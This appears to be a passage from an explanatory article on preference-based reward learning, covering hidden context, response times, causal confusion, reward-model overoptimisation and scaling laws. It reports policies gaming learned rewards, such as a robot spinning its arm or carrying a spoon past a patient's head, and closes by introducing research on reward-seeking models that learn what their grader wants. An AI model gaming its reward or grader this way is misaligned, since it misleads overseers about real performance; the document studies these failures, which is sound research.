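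Regret predicted these preferences better than partial return did. Its average loss was 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. The regret model typically gave the clip that a person chose a probability of about 57%, and the partial return model about 54%. The difference is small, but more direct evidence also supports regret. Among pairs with the same gap in reward collected, people tended to prefer the clip that left the van better placed.

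With about 180 preferences or more, both the regret model and the partial return model always led to near-optimal driving, but with fewer, the regret model succeeded more often. The partial return model had an advantage in this comparison, because Knox and colleagues had collected some of the data specifically to help it. Without those data, it led to worse results than driving at random.

Partial return also has a weakness in tasks that end when the agent reaches its goal. Comparisons of equally long clips can't reveal a constant added to every step's reward, so the learner can't distinguish a penalty of 1 per step from a reward of 1 per step. The penalty leads an agent to reach the goal quickly, while the reward leads it to avoid the goal for as long as possible.

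Inferring preferences from regret also requires two demanding assumptions. People must recognise good decisions when they see them, and they must prefer a sensible decision with a bad outcome to a foolish one that happened to work, such as buying a winning lottery ticket. The delivery task involved no chance, so it didn't test the second assumption. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge by either decisions or outcomes, depending on their training and how the interface presents the question.

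### When comparisons hide how much people care

All of these models can describe a single person. Reward models usually learn from many people at once, which creates a further problem. Suppose people disagree about two answers:

| Group | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of people | 1 | 0 |
| 40% of people | 0 | 10 |
| Average | 0.6 | 4 |

If everyone votes for the answer they value more, A wins 60% of comparisons, and the Bradley–Terry formula scores it higher than B by ln(60/40), or about 0.4. But B's average value is almost seven times as high as A's. Collecting more votes would only make the estimate of A's lead more precise.

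The votes would be the same if the minority valued B at 0.1 instead of 10, but then A would have the higher average. No method that uses only these votes can be right in both cases. When one person sometimes contradicts themselves, the split between their votes can indicate how strongly they feel, but here it shows only how many people are on each side.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's labels but isn't in the reward model's input. It includes who the labeller is, which instructions they followed and what mistakes they made. In their main example, a chatbot helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Training on users' comparisons makes the chatbot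 mention the grant less, which slightly improves the answers for most users but seriously harms those who need the money.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons of random pairs, standard preference learning ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average win rate against the others. The ranking of two options can therefore depend on which other options are included. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and 40% prefer B to A. With only these two answers, the learner ranks A first. Now add a third answer, C, so that the 60% rank the answers A, B, C and the 40% rank them B, C, A. A wins 60% of its comparisons against each rival. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, an average of 70%. The learner now ranks B first, although most people still prefer A to B and nobody prefers C to B.

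In the original example, this gives the right answer only because the minority cares more about B. If the majority cared more about A, adding C would make the ranking worse. The result depends on which answers the developers included, and that choice has nothing to do with how much people care.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the learned ranking matches average utility when individual values vary around the average independently and in the same way for every option. This assumption is plausible when the variation comes from careless errors, but not in the Pell Grant example, where opinions vary far more on one kind of answer than on others.

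They also tested hidden context on a dataset from Anthropic in which raters judged half of the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. The reward model's training data did not include which criterion was used for each pair. They measured how often the model scored a harmful answer higher than a safe one on prompts designed to trick chatbots. A model trained only on the harmlessness half did so 3.7% of the time, compared with 25.1% for a model trained on both halves.

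Their remedy is a reward model that estimates a range of values for each answer instead of one score. Ranking answers by the low end of that range cut the rate to 13.4%, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. This is a good way to avoid answers that some people find harmful. It would still rank the Pell Grant answer low, because the low end of that answer's range reflects the users who don't need it.

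Whether strong feelings should count for more is partly an ethical question. Averaging utilities assumes that a value of 10 for one person and 1 for another are on the same scale. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. But a developer who does want to give extra weight to people with more at stake needs evidence that comparisons don't provide.

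### Response time as evidence of strength

How quickly people answer may indicate how strong their preferences are. In psychology's drift-diffusion model, a person builds up noisy evidence for one option or the other and answers when the total reaches a threshold b on either side. The evidence builds at a rate v, the difference in value between the options, so people with stronger preferences tend to answer faster. The probability of choosing the better option is 1 / (1 + exp(−2bv)), which is the Bradley–Terry formula on a different scale. *ResponseRank* (2025), which uses response times to train reward models, reviews theoretical and experimental support for treating faster answers as a sign of stronger preferences.

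The average response time in this model is b × tanh(bv) / v. With a threshold of 1, people who value A over B by 1 take 0.76 time units on average, while those who value B over A by 10 take 0.1. In the example above, A would still win about 53% of the votes, but the votes for B would arrive much faster.

Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, turn this into an estimate by giving faster votes more weight. They prove that the weighted average approaches the true average difference in value, here 0.6 − 4 = −3.4, even if each person votes once and anonymously. The threshold doesn't have to be known in advance, because the method can estimate it from the response times.

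The test of the new method used 13,793 choices in which 98 people could take a small reward now or a larger one later. The aim was to recover the group's average trade-off between money and delay from anonymous samples. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the new method reached about 0.998 with 5,000 choices, while the standard one levelled off at 0.993–0.994. The gain was small because the standard method was already close. Standard preference datasets for language models don't record response times, so the test gives little evidence of how much the method would help there.

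In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) use response times to adapt a reward model to a new person. Their model takes a few of the person's past comparisons as input and predicts the next one without further training. They prove that with comparisons alone, the model stays wrong about some people no matter how many examples it gets, and that adding response times removes this obstacle. The impossibility proof covers a simple one-layer transformer that can only apply a fixed linear rule to its input, so a deeper model might succeed with comparisons alone.

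Inferring preferences from response times also requires a model of the chooser. Echenique and colleagues assume in their main analysis that everyone has the same threshold, but acknowledge that caution may vary between people and over time. With text, labellers spend much of the response time reading, so long summaries could make their preferences look weak. If a labeller with a quota picks the smooth bridge summary after two seconds, the method will count that click as a strong preference.

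## Why can a model that predicts the labels still have learned the wrong preference?

A reward model can learn the wrong preference even if every label is right and the learner has a correct model of how labellers choose. When two features vary together in the labelled examples, the labels are consistent with a preference for either one. The difference shows only when the features stop varying together, which often happens when a policy is optimised.

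### Two preferences that fit the same labels

Suppose labellers care only about how many defects a bridge summary mentions, and each extra defect is worth one point to them. In the summaries they compare, each extra defect also takes exactly ten extra words. A developer trains a reward model of the form

r = a × defects + b × words

This model fits the labels equally well whenever a + 10b = 1. The right weights are a = 1 and b = 0, but a = 0 and b = 0.1 produce the same score gap for every pair in the data.

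Developers can't find out which weights are right by collecting more labels of the same kind or by testing the model's predictions on comparisons held out from training, because both contain the same correlation. Details of training that have nothing to do with what people want determine which set of weights the model learns. For example, a procedure that favours small weights would produce about 0.01 per defect and 0.1 per word, because word counts vary more than defect counts.

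Suppose a policy writes summary A, which mentions three defects in 40 words, and summary B, which mentions one defect in 90 words. Labellers would prefer A 88% of the time. A model that scores only length scores B 5 points higher than A and predicts that labellers would prefer A less than 1% of the time.

Even an imperfect correlation can mislead a model. If the longer summary is better in 97 pairs out of 100, a model that uses only length correctly predicts 97% of error-free labels. Researchers call a feature like length spurious when it correlates with people's preferences but doesn't cause them, and they call mistaking such a feature for the cause causal confusion.

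In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) deliberately made size and colour perfectly correlated in simulated scenes. A robot had to handle the larger of two cubes, which always had the same colour within each task. One reward model, which saw camera images of a robot pulling cubes, picked the right clip every time in new scenes with the usual colours, but 5% of the time when the colours were swapped. In three similar tasks, accuracy after the swap was between 17% and 61%.

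Accuracy after the swap was much higher, at 54–99%, when the models received numerical descriptions of the scene instead of images. The correlation was the same in both cases, so its effect depends on which feature is easier to extract from the input. Increasing the data from 200 to 2,000 comparisons per task helped the standard method only slightly.

### High accuracy, poor behaviour

An earlier experiment shows how a policy behaves when its reward model has learned the wrong preference. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) used three simulated robot tasks: reaching for a target with an arm, feeding a patient with a spoon and scratching a patient's itch. For each task, they recorded 324 runs and compared every pair, which gave 52,326 comparisons. They labelled the comparisons using the true reward, so every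 label was correct.

| Task | Accuracy on held-out comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the failing policy scored higher on the learned reward than the policy trained on the true reward did, so weak optimisation can't explain these failures.

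In the reaching task, good runs happened to be slightly faster, so the model learned a small positive weight on speed. The policy then folded the arm and spun it so much faster than in the recorded runs that the speed term outweighed everything else in the reward. In the feeding task, nearly all runs approached the patient's mouth from the front, so moving the spoon closer to the mouth also meant moving it further back. The model rewarded moving it back, and the robot carried the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head.

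The data were less varied than the large number of comparisons might suggest, because all of the comparisons involved the same 324 runs. These runs came from a skilled policy that took random actions between 0% and 100% of the time. Many features distinguish skilled movement from random movement, so a model can easily predict the labels for the wrong reasons. The held-out runs came from the same mixture, so a model could predict their labels in the same way. Increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised success at feeding from 6% to 60% but barely helped with scratching.

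### What makes the confusion worse

Tien and colleagues then varied the conditions to find out what causes the problem.

Irrelevant inputs were one reason the reward model learned the wrong preference. Performance on the reaching task improved drastically when the researchers removed joint angles and speeds from the model's input. The same step didn't help with the feeding task, because the spoon's position matters there and the model had used it wrongly.

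Missing inputs also made the learned reward worse. In a version of the feeding task where the learned reward normally led to 97% success, hiding what happened to the food cut success to 4%. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without seeing the food, so the robot could feed someone without that information, but the reward model needed it to learn what counted as feeding them. Likewise, a reward model for bridge summaries that can't see the inspection report can't detect that a summary omits a defect.

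The scratching model had every measurement it needed but failed to combine them. A scratch requires contact in the right place, some movement and limited force at the same time. Performance rose sharply when the researchers added one input recording whether a scratch had occurred.

Labelling mistakes made the policies worse without lowering test accuracy much. A simulated labeller who got fewer than 3% of comparisons wrong was enough to degrade the policies badly. Some reward models with 99.5% accuracy on held-out comparisons led to worse policies than models with 98.5%. In one comparison, a larger reward model matched the true reward more closely than a smaller one on the recorded runs, but less closely on the runs that the optimised policy produced.

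The method sometimes succeeds. In HalfCheetah, where a simulated two-legged animal learns to run, the true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which was directly available to the model. When the reward was learned from at least 7,140 comparisons, the policy trained on the true reward scored about as high under the learned reward as the policy trained on the learned reward, or higher. The policies trained on the learned reward still ran less well than they could have, but Tien and colleagues attribute this to the reinforcement learning.

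These experiments used small networks and simulated labels, so the success rates don't carry over to language models, though the mechanism probably does. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) links it to work in which policies raised their scores by writing longer answers. One proposed remedy, used in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), is to add pairs that differ only in irrelevant features and label them as ties.

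### Rewards that fail to train a new policy

Errors in a reward model can go unnoticed while it trains alongside a policy, because the policy visits only some situations and labellers keep correcting the model there. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) looked for errors in other situations by freezing the finished reward model and training a new policy on it from scratch.

In one HalfCheetah experiment, researchers varied how much the original policy practised between rounds of labelling, while keeping the number of comparisons at 2,000. The original policy ran better with 8 million total steps of practice than with 1 million, but new policies trained on its reward ran worse.

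The likely reason is that a well-practised policy produces mostly clips of good running. Its reward model is therefore trained on few clips of an animal going from stumbling to running, which is where every new policy has to begin. The original policy went through that stage with an earlier version of the reward model.

In a second experiment, an agent on a grid earned reward for staying in one of two rooms, and the original policy rarely left that room. The labels therefore contained little information about the other room, and the reward model gave some squares there very high scores by accident. Some new policies headed for those squares and earned almost no true reward. Averaging five reward models solved the problem in this environment, because this shrank the accidental high scores. The original policy did about equally well with or without averaging, so a developer who tested only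 that policy would have seen no difference.

Both environments are simple, and in a smaller grid extra practice did not make new policies noticeably worse. Later results are mixed. *EvIL* (2024) reports similar failures for rewards inferred from demonstrations, and better results after averaging several reward models and periodically resetting the policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) used preferences to correct flawed hand-written rewards. New policies trained on the corrected rewards were nearly optimal in simulations of traffic, a pandemic and glucose control, but the glucose policy got worse when training ran much longer than it had during the correction.

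Retraining matters for transfer because developers may want to reuse a reward model to train the next, more capable language model. If the reward works only with the policy it was trained alongside, the labels have trained that policy without producing a preference that other policies can learn from.

### Following the value or the style

Language models' existing knowledge of people might help them recognise which of two correlated features a person cares about. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests this. It gives the example of a patient who keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain the options, and these doctors all happen to practise family medicine. An assistant could infer that the patient wants clear explanations or that they want family doctors.

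The benchmark first pairs a value with a superficial feature. For instance, a user always prefers an AI tool that avoids harm and writes formally to one that promotes justice and writes informally. The test question then swaps the writing styles, so the harm-avoiding tool writes informally and the justice-promoting tool writes formally. A model has followed the value if it predicts that the user will choose the harm-avoiding tool, and the style if it predicts the other.

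The values came from the philosopher W. D. Ross's list of moral duties and the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values. People recruited online helped the researchers pick 20 contrasts that seemed superficial and neutral. Each prompt contained 5, 20 or 40 of the user's choices and one test question.

Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta followed the value only 30% of the time on average, ranging from 23% for GPT-4.1 mini to 40% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Giving them more examples made no difference, as expected when every example contains the same pairing. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the average to 25%, and telling them to follow the underlying value raised it only to 33%.

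The examples don't determine the right answer, however. A user who always chose the formal tool may care about formality itself, and Ashkinaze and colleagues agree that predicting the value isn't always reasonable. When they told people which value the user held, people predicted the user's original choice 91% of the time, but that is an easier task than inferring the value from choices. Language models also did well when told the values. They could recognise a value in a description but rarely identified it as what the choices had in common.

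The 30% figure therefore measures which explanation these models favour when the evidence supports each equally. It doesn't show what they would learn from natural data, where the pairing is never perfect. Nor does it show what they would learn from training on preferences, because the examples appeared only in the prompt. The nine models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the figure may not hold for current ones.

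### From one preference dataset to another

Tests on natural datasets are less controlled but more realistic. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on one dataset and tested them on others with the same broad aim. The helpfulness datasets were Anthropic Helpful, HelpSteer3 and UltraFeedback, and the harmlessness datasets were Anthropic Harmless, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL.

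In weak-to-strong training, a small model labels data for a larger one. This imitates a future where people supervise systems more capable than themselves. Researchers hope the larger model, the student, will outperform the smaller one, its teacher, despite the teacher's mistakes.

In some cases the student's advantage disappeared outside the training dataset. A Llama student trained on Anthropic Harmless beat its teacher by 3.1 percentage points on held-out comparisons from that dataset, but only matched it on RAIL. A Qwen student trained on PKU-SafeRLHF, with an extra term that rewarded confident predictions, gained 1.2 points on that dataset but lost 0.4 on Anthropic Harmless.

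These cases aren't typical of the standard method, whose gains usually carried over to other datasets. Across both model families, its students beat their teachers in 22 of 24 tests on datasets they hadn't trained on. The average gain over all 24 tests was 2.4 points, compared with 1.2 points on the datasets they had trained on.

Even without a weak teacher, models were less accurate on datasets they weren't trained on. A Llama model trained on the original HelpSteer3 labels was 79% accurate on HelpSteer3 but 61% accurate on Anthropic Helpful. A model trained on Anthropic Helpful was 73% accurate there. Across all pairs of datasets, training on a different dataset from the one used for testing lowered accuracy by an average of 5.2 points.

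Held-out accuracy can also understate how much a model has learned. A Llama model trained on Anthropic Harmless scored only 73% on that dataset but 93% on PKU-SafeRLHF, where a model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF itself scored 89%. Accuracy depends on how hard the pairs are as well as on what the model has learned.

Part of the 5.2-point loss may come from real disagreement. The datasets differ in prompts, style and labelling rules, and UltraFeedback's preferences come from GPT-4. A reward model that has learned one group's preferences correctly should sometimes disagree with another group's. Le and colleagues acknowledge they can't separate these causes.

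Le and colleagues' tests could also miss a length bias. The preferred answer was the longer one in 56–59% of pairs in the helpfulness datasets, but in only 34–43% in the harmlessness datasets. A model that had learned to favour length from one helpfulness dataset would therefore tend to be right on the other two. The bias would lower its accuracy only on harmlessness data, which they didn't test it on.

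### Why a low test error isn't a guarantee

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a low enough test error guarantees that the optimised policy has low regret, meaning that it falls only slightly short of the best possible true reward. But they also prove that for any fixed test error, however small, the policy can still do badly under some realistic data distributions. They call this an error-regret mismatch.

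A simplified case shows how a model can predict the labels and still have learned the wrong preference. Suppose a policy can write only a few kinds of summary, and the test error ε is the average gap between learned and true reward over the data. Let p be the rarest kind's share of the data.

The policy picks the kind with the highest learned score. If this isn't the best kind, the model must have overrated it, underrated the best one, or both, and these two errors together must be at least as large as the regret. Each kind makes up at least p of the data, so errors of that size add at least p × regret to the average. Therefore

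regret ≤ ε / p

The first result holds because p is fixed for a given dataset, so reducing ε far enough makes the regret arbitrarily small.

For the second result, ε stays at 0.01 and we choose the data. Suppose ordinary summaries are worth 1 and the model scores them correctly. One kind of summary omits the corroded bearing and is worth 0, but the model scores it 1.5. If one summary in 200 is of this kind, the average error is 1.5/200 = 0.0075, which is within the limit. The optimised policy still writes this kind every time, so its regret is 1, the worst possible. Guaranteeing a regret of at most 0.1 on these data would require a test error of at most 0.0005. However small the error limit, the same failure occurs if the bad summary is rare enough.

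Fluri and colleagues show that similar problems persist with regularisation, such as a KL penalty. In this example, with β = 0.05, the bad summary still grows from 0.5% of the output to 99%. With β = 0.5 it stays near 1%, but a summary that really is half a point better would also become only about 2.7 times as likely.

The first result is of little use for language models, because they can write so many different summaries that almost any particular one has a probability close to zero, which makes ε/p enormous. In practice, a reward model's tendency to score similar summaries alike protects users, because being right about common summaries helps it with rare ones. The average test error doesn't measure how well this works for the summaries that a policy will write.

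### How far to trust held-out accuracy

Developers usually report how many pairs a reward model ranks correctly rather than its average error. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (2026) derives what this accuracy guarantees when an evaluator picks the best of K options and the outcomes lie between 0 and 1. If A is the share of all pairs among those options that it ranks correctly, then

average regret ≤ (1 − A) × K × (K − 1) / 2

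With 96% accuracy, the limit on average regret is 0.04 for two options and 0.4 for five. For eight options, the limit exceeds 1, the largest possible regret, so it guarantees nothing. Each best-of-16 batch contains 120 pairs, and getting one pair wrong can be enough to rank a poor summary first. Guaranteeing an average regret of at most 0.1 for such a batch would take 99.92% accuracy, even though accuracy here is measured on the same options the model chooses from.

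This is a worst case, in which every mistake involves the top two options and the second is almost worthless. Real models more often misrank summaries of similar quality, which does little harm. You can't tell from accuracy alone which kind of mistake a model makes.

High held-out accuracy is good evidence that a reward model can rank more answers like those in its training data, but much weaker evidence of how well a policy optimised against the model will perform. The choice of test data also matters. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found that accuracy on the prompts used in training was a much better guide to which reward model would train the better policy than accuracy on a general benchmark.

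Developers can learn more from pairs in which each option has only one of the suspected features. For bridge summaries, they could pair a short summary that mentions the bearing with a long one that leaves it out. This only works for features they already suspect. Probably nobody would have thought to test whether a reaching robot gets credit for spinning. Tien and colleagues found out by training a policy and watching what it did.

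## How far can a learned preference be optimised before it fails?

Researchers have to track the true reward as well as the proxy score to find where further optimisation starts to make results worse. Paying people to judge every policy would be expensive, so a large "gold" reward model can take their place, and its score counts as the true reward within the experiment. The gold model labels pairs of answers, and a smaller proxy reward model is trained on those labels. The researchers then optimise a policy against the proxy and score the results with the gold model.

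*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* is the starting point for this work. Its gold model had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and its proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers to varied written instructions, always marking the answer it had scored higher as the better one, so the labels contained no careless mistakes.

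### Two curves with a peak

The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Gao and colleagues found that a simple formula describes the gold score for each method of optimisation:

best-of-n: gain = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (α − β × ln d)

The gain is the rise in gold score over the starting policy, and d is the square root of the KL divergence from that policy. The constants α and β are fitted to the data, separately for each method. Roughly, α describes how fast optimisation pays off at first and β how strongly the proxy's errors pull the gain back down. (This β is unrelated to the weight of a KL penalty.)

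For best-of-n, the divergence depends only on n:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the gain is highest at d = α/(2β) = 2. This is a KL divergence of 4, which corresponds to choosing from about 147 answers.

| n | KL divergence | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
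| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

With these constants, 16 answers give 90% of the best possible gain, and stopping too late reduces the gain only slightly. The gain would return to zero only at a divergence of 16, or about 24 million answers. But the curve is an average over many prompts, and a proxy can fail much sooner on some of them. In Gans's three-answer example, best-of-n was worse than no selection once n reached 19.

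The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), then falls more gradually than the best-of-n curve. Its gain returns to zero at 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak, compared with 4 times for best-of-n. The formula probably doesn't hold for very light optimisation, because it implies that the curve is infinitely steep at d = 0.

Gao and colleagues chose the formula for the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000 and found that the formula had predicted the results well. This is stronger evidence than a good fit to existing data. However, they couldn't find a satisfactory formula for the proxy score, which is the only score a developer normally sees.

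A KL divergence that is safe for one method may not be safe for another. Reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score and to pass the point where that score peaked. A policy can change in ways that affect neither score, which adds divergence without adding optimisation. When the researchers plotted the gold score against the proxy score rather than against divergence, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

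### What moves the peak

Larger proxies withstood more optimisation. In both formulas, β fell smoothly and roughly linearly with the logarithm of proxy size, so Gao and colleagues could predict the height of the peak for a given size.

More labels also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size predicted the gold model's choices barely better than chance. Quadrupling the number of labels raised the gold score substantially, but training four times on the same labels didn't raise it.

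Gao and colleagues also suspected that two proxies with the same loss on held-out labels would withstand optimisation equally well, whatever their size and amount of training data, and they found weak support for this. That is consistent with the robots that learned the wrong preference despite high accuracy, because Gao's proxies were all trained on the same kind of data and differed only in their size and how much of that data they had.

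A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, since it started from better answers. But both reached their highest gold score at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. With only two sizes tested, this is weak evidence about much larger policies. A KL penalty didn't improve the gold score at a given divergence, and its effect was much like that of stopping early.

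The reinforcement learning formula also implies that collecting new labels during training would increase the gain. Suppose developers cover the distance d in k equal rounds and train a new reward model on fresh labels before each one. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the gain is β × d × ln k higher than with a single round. At the distance where a single round would peak, its gain is β × d, so four rounds would multiply the gain by 1 + ln 4, or about 2.4. Gao and colleagues did not test this, and the formula must break down when the rounds become very short.

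### Overoptimisation without a reward model

Some methods train a policy on comparison labels directly. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which runs the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty in reverse. Instead of deriving a policy from rewards, it treats any trained policy as implying a reward for each answer, where β is the penalty's weight:

r = β × ln(probability under the trained policy / probability under the starting policy) + a constant

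The constant is the same for all answers to a prompt, so it cancels out when DPO compares two of them. DPO puts the implied rewards into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts the policy until those rewards fit the labels.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that overoptimisation can occur even without a separate model to score outputs. They trained language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on human comparisons of Reddit summaries, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, with seven penalty weights each. They then used GPT-4 to judge how often the resulting summaries beat the ones in the dataset.

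Under all three methods, this win rate rose and then fell as policies moved further from their starting point. With a weak penalty, policies often did best after training on only a quarter of the data, then got worse. The smallest model began to decline almost immediately. IPO, which trains towards a fixed gap between the two implied rewards instead of an ever larger one, was the least affected, and the largest model trained with it showed little or no decline.

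Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to labels that don't constrain the policy enough. Training uses only the probabilities of the summaries in the dataset, and many policies fit the labels equally well. Some of these policies have shifted probability to summaries that nobody compared.

Length was part of the problem, especially for the smallest model, but correcting for it didn't remove the decline and may have made it worse. For DPO and SLiC, the accuracy of the implied rewards had little or no correlation with the win rate, so developers couldn't have found the best policy by checking how well each one fit the labels.

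Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. A quadratic curve in d, the shape used for best-of-n, fitted about equally well. The results therefore support a peak much more strongly than they support any exact shape for the curve around it.

### How much does more data buy?

Gao and colleagues varied the number of labels but did not find a clean rule for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. With M comparisons and a divergence budget K, which is the largest KL divergence allowed, the achievable gain grows roughly as

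√(min(ln M, K))

The smaller of the two sets the limit. More labels don't raise that limit if K is small, and neither does more optimisation if there are few labels.

The proof uses a simplified world where the true rewards of answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For each prompt, a fraction p of all answers is suitable. The starting policy's choice of answers does not depend on their rewards, so its answers are average.

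The limit from K follows from a standard inequality on how far an average can rise when a distribution moves by a given KL divergence. For any positive number t,

gain ≤ K/t + t × σ²/2

The tightest limit comes from t = √(2K)/σ, which gives σ√(2K).

The number of comparisons, M, limits the gain because the labels contain no information about answers that were never compared. M comparisons include at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt, so a policy can't do better than pick the best of those 2pM. The best of N normal draws is on average at most σ√(2 ln N) above the mean, so the gain is limited to about σ√(2 ln(2pM)).

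Aouad and colleagues show that a policy can come close to these limits by using all the comparisons on a small set of answers and comparing every pair in it. 300,000 comparisons are enough to rank 775 answers completely. The policy then picks the best of a random batch from that set, with the batch size chosen to stay within K. When K and the number of relevant answers are large, its gain is smaller than the upper limit by a factor of at most about √2. The same growth rate holds when label noise follows the Bradley–Terry formula, although more comparisons may be needed before it appears.

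The square root of a logarithm grows very slowly. If p is 1 and K isn't the limit, tenfold increases in data have the following effect:

| Comparisons | √(ln M) | Increase in gain |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 2.39 | – |
| 3,000 | 2.83 | 18% |
| 30,000 | 3.21 | 13% |
| 300,000 | 3.55 | 11% |
| 3,000,000 | 3.86 | 9% |

To double the gain, developers would have to raise the number of comparisons to its fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion. Each tenfold increase raises the gain by a larger percentage when p is smaller. If only one answer in a hundred suits the prompt, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons is like going from 300 to 3,000, so the gain rises by 18% instead of 11%.

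The experiment followed the gold-model design with newer and larger models. A gold model with 70 billion parameters labelled 300 pairs of answers to each of 1,000 prompts that people had sent to chatbots. Proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters learned from 600 to 300,000 of these labels. Each proxy then chose among n answers to each of 128 new prompts, with n as high as 8,192, and the researchers recorded its highest average gold score at any n.

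The formula accounted for 97–99% of the variation in these peaks when labels were error-free, and for roughly 95–96% when noise flipped about a third of them. For the smallest proxy with error-free labels, a curve proportional to M accounted for only 57% and one proportional to √M for 80%, so the data clearly rule out growth that fast. They distinguish less well between √(ln M) and ln M, which accounted for 99.2% and 99.0% respectively in the same case. For the smallest proxy with noisy labels, ln M fitted slightly better, while √(ln M) fitted better for the two larger proxies with error-free labels.

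These results support the formula more than they support the explanation behind it. The proof assumes that labels carry no information about answers that nobody compared, but the proxies picked good answers to prompts they had never seen. The theory represents this kind of generalisation only through p, and crudely. The proof also assumes that gold scores are normally distributed, which they weren't. The formula fitted anyway, which suggests that it doesn't depend closely on those assumptions, but it's still unclear why it works.

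Aouad and colleagues advise developers to increase the KL budget, K, in step with ln(pM). A smaller budget leaves information in the labels unused, and a larger one risks overoptimisation. Each tenfold increase in data then allows about 2.3 more units of KL divergence, which in best-of-n means choosing from ten times as many answers. A developer with 30,000 comparisons would need ten times the labels and ten times the candidate answers to increase the gain by perhaps 11–18%.

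Nobody knows p for a real system, so the advice covers how fast to raise the budget but not where to start. The experiment didn't test this advice directly. The researchers found each peak from the gold scores, which a developer can't do, and they left tests with human labels and with actual policy training to future work.

### A judge that agrees with the labels by construction

In a gold-model experiment, the same model supplies the labels and scores the outcome, so the labels are correct by definition, or at worst noisy. Human labels come from a proxy task. The labeller who chose the smooth bridge summary sincerely preferred it, but it was the wrong choice for the official. Gao and colleagues name the absence of this kind of error as the main limitation of their work. Their curves include the errors a proxy model makes in learning from labels, but not any difference between the labels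 and what people want.

The size of the omission could be large. Take the best-of-n curve from the example above, with α = 1 and β = 0.25, and suppose that optimised summaries also lose details that labellers overlook and the official needs. If this costs the official 0.5 for each unit of d, the official's gain is

d × (0.5 − 0.25 × d)

This curve peaks at d = 1, or about 6 answers. At 147 answers, where the gold score is highest, the official gains nothing. The harm in this example is invented, and the real effect could be smaller or even a benefit. But no gold-model experiment could detect the effect, and neither a larger proxy nor more labels would remove it, because both only bring the proxy closer to the gold model.

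The choice of models can also make the results look better. Gao and colleagues used GPT-3 models for both gold and proxy, and they warn that such models may be correlated. If a proxy shares the gold model's mistakes, optimising for those mistakes doesn't lower the gold score. This is less of a concern for Aouad and colleagues, who took their gold model and proxies from different families (Llama and Qwen). Rafailov and colleagues used human labels and a separate judge, so their peaks don't depend on built-in agreement between the labels and the judge. But their judge only compared summaries, as the labellers had.

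Tasks with known answers avoid this problem. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained a language model on yes-or-no legal questions with a handwritten proxy that rewarded citations, legal jargon and length. The proxy score rose steadily, while the share of questions answered correctly fell from 50% to 7.2%. Almost all of the drop occurred because the model stopped giving an answer in the required form, probably in part because longer text left no room for it. The researchers could detect the drop because they had correct answers that came from neither the proxy nor its source. However, the proxy was not learned from anyone's preferences, and few tasks that need learned preferences have known answers.

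### When the policy learns what the grader wants

The fitted curves also assume that the policy has no strategy for dealing with its grader, which can be a reward model, a test script or any other process that scores its output. Gao and colleagues cautioned that the trends might break down once models are capable enough to have such a strategy. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether training produces one. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what its grader rewards.

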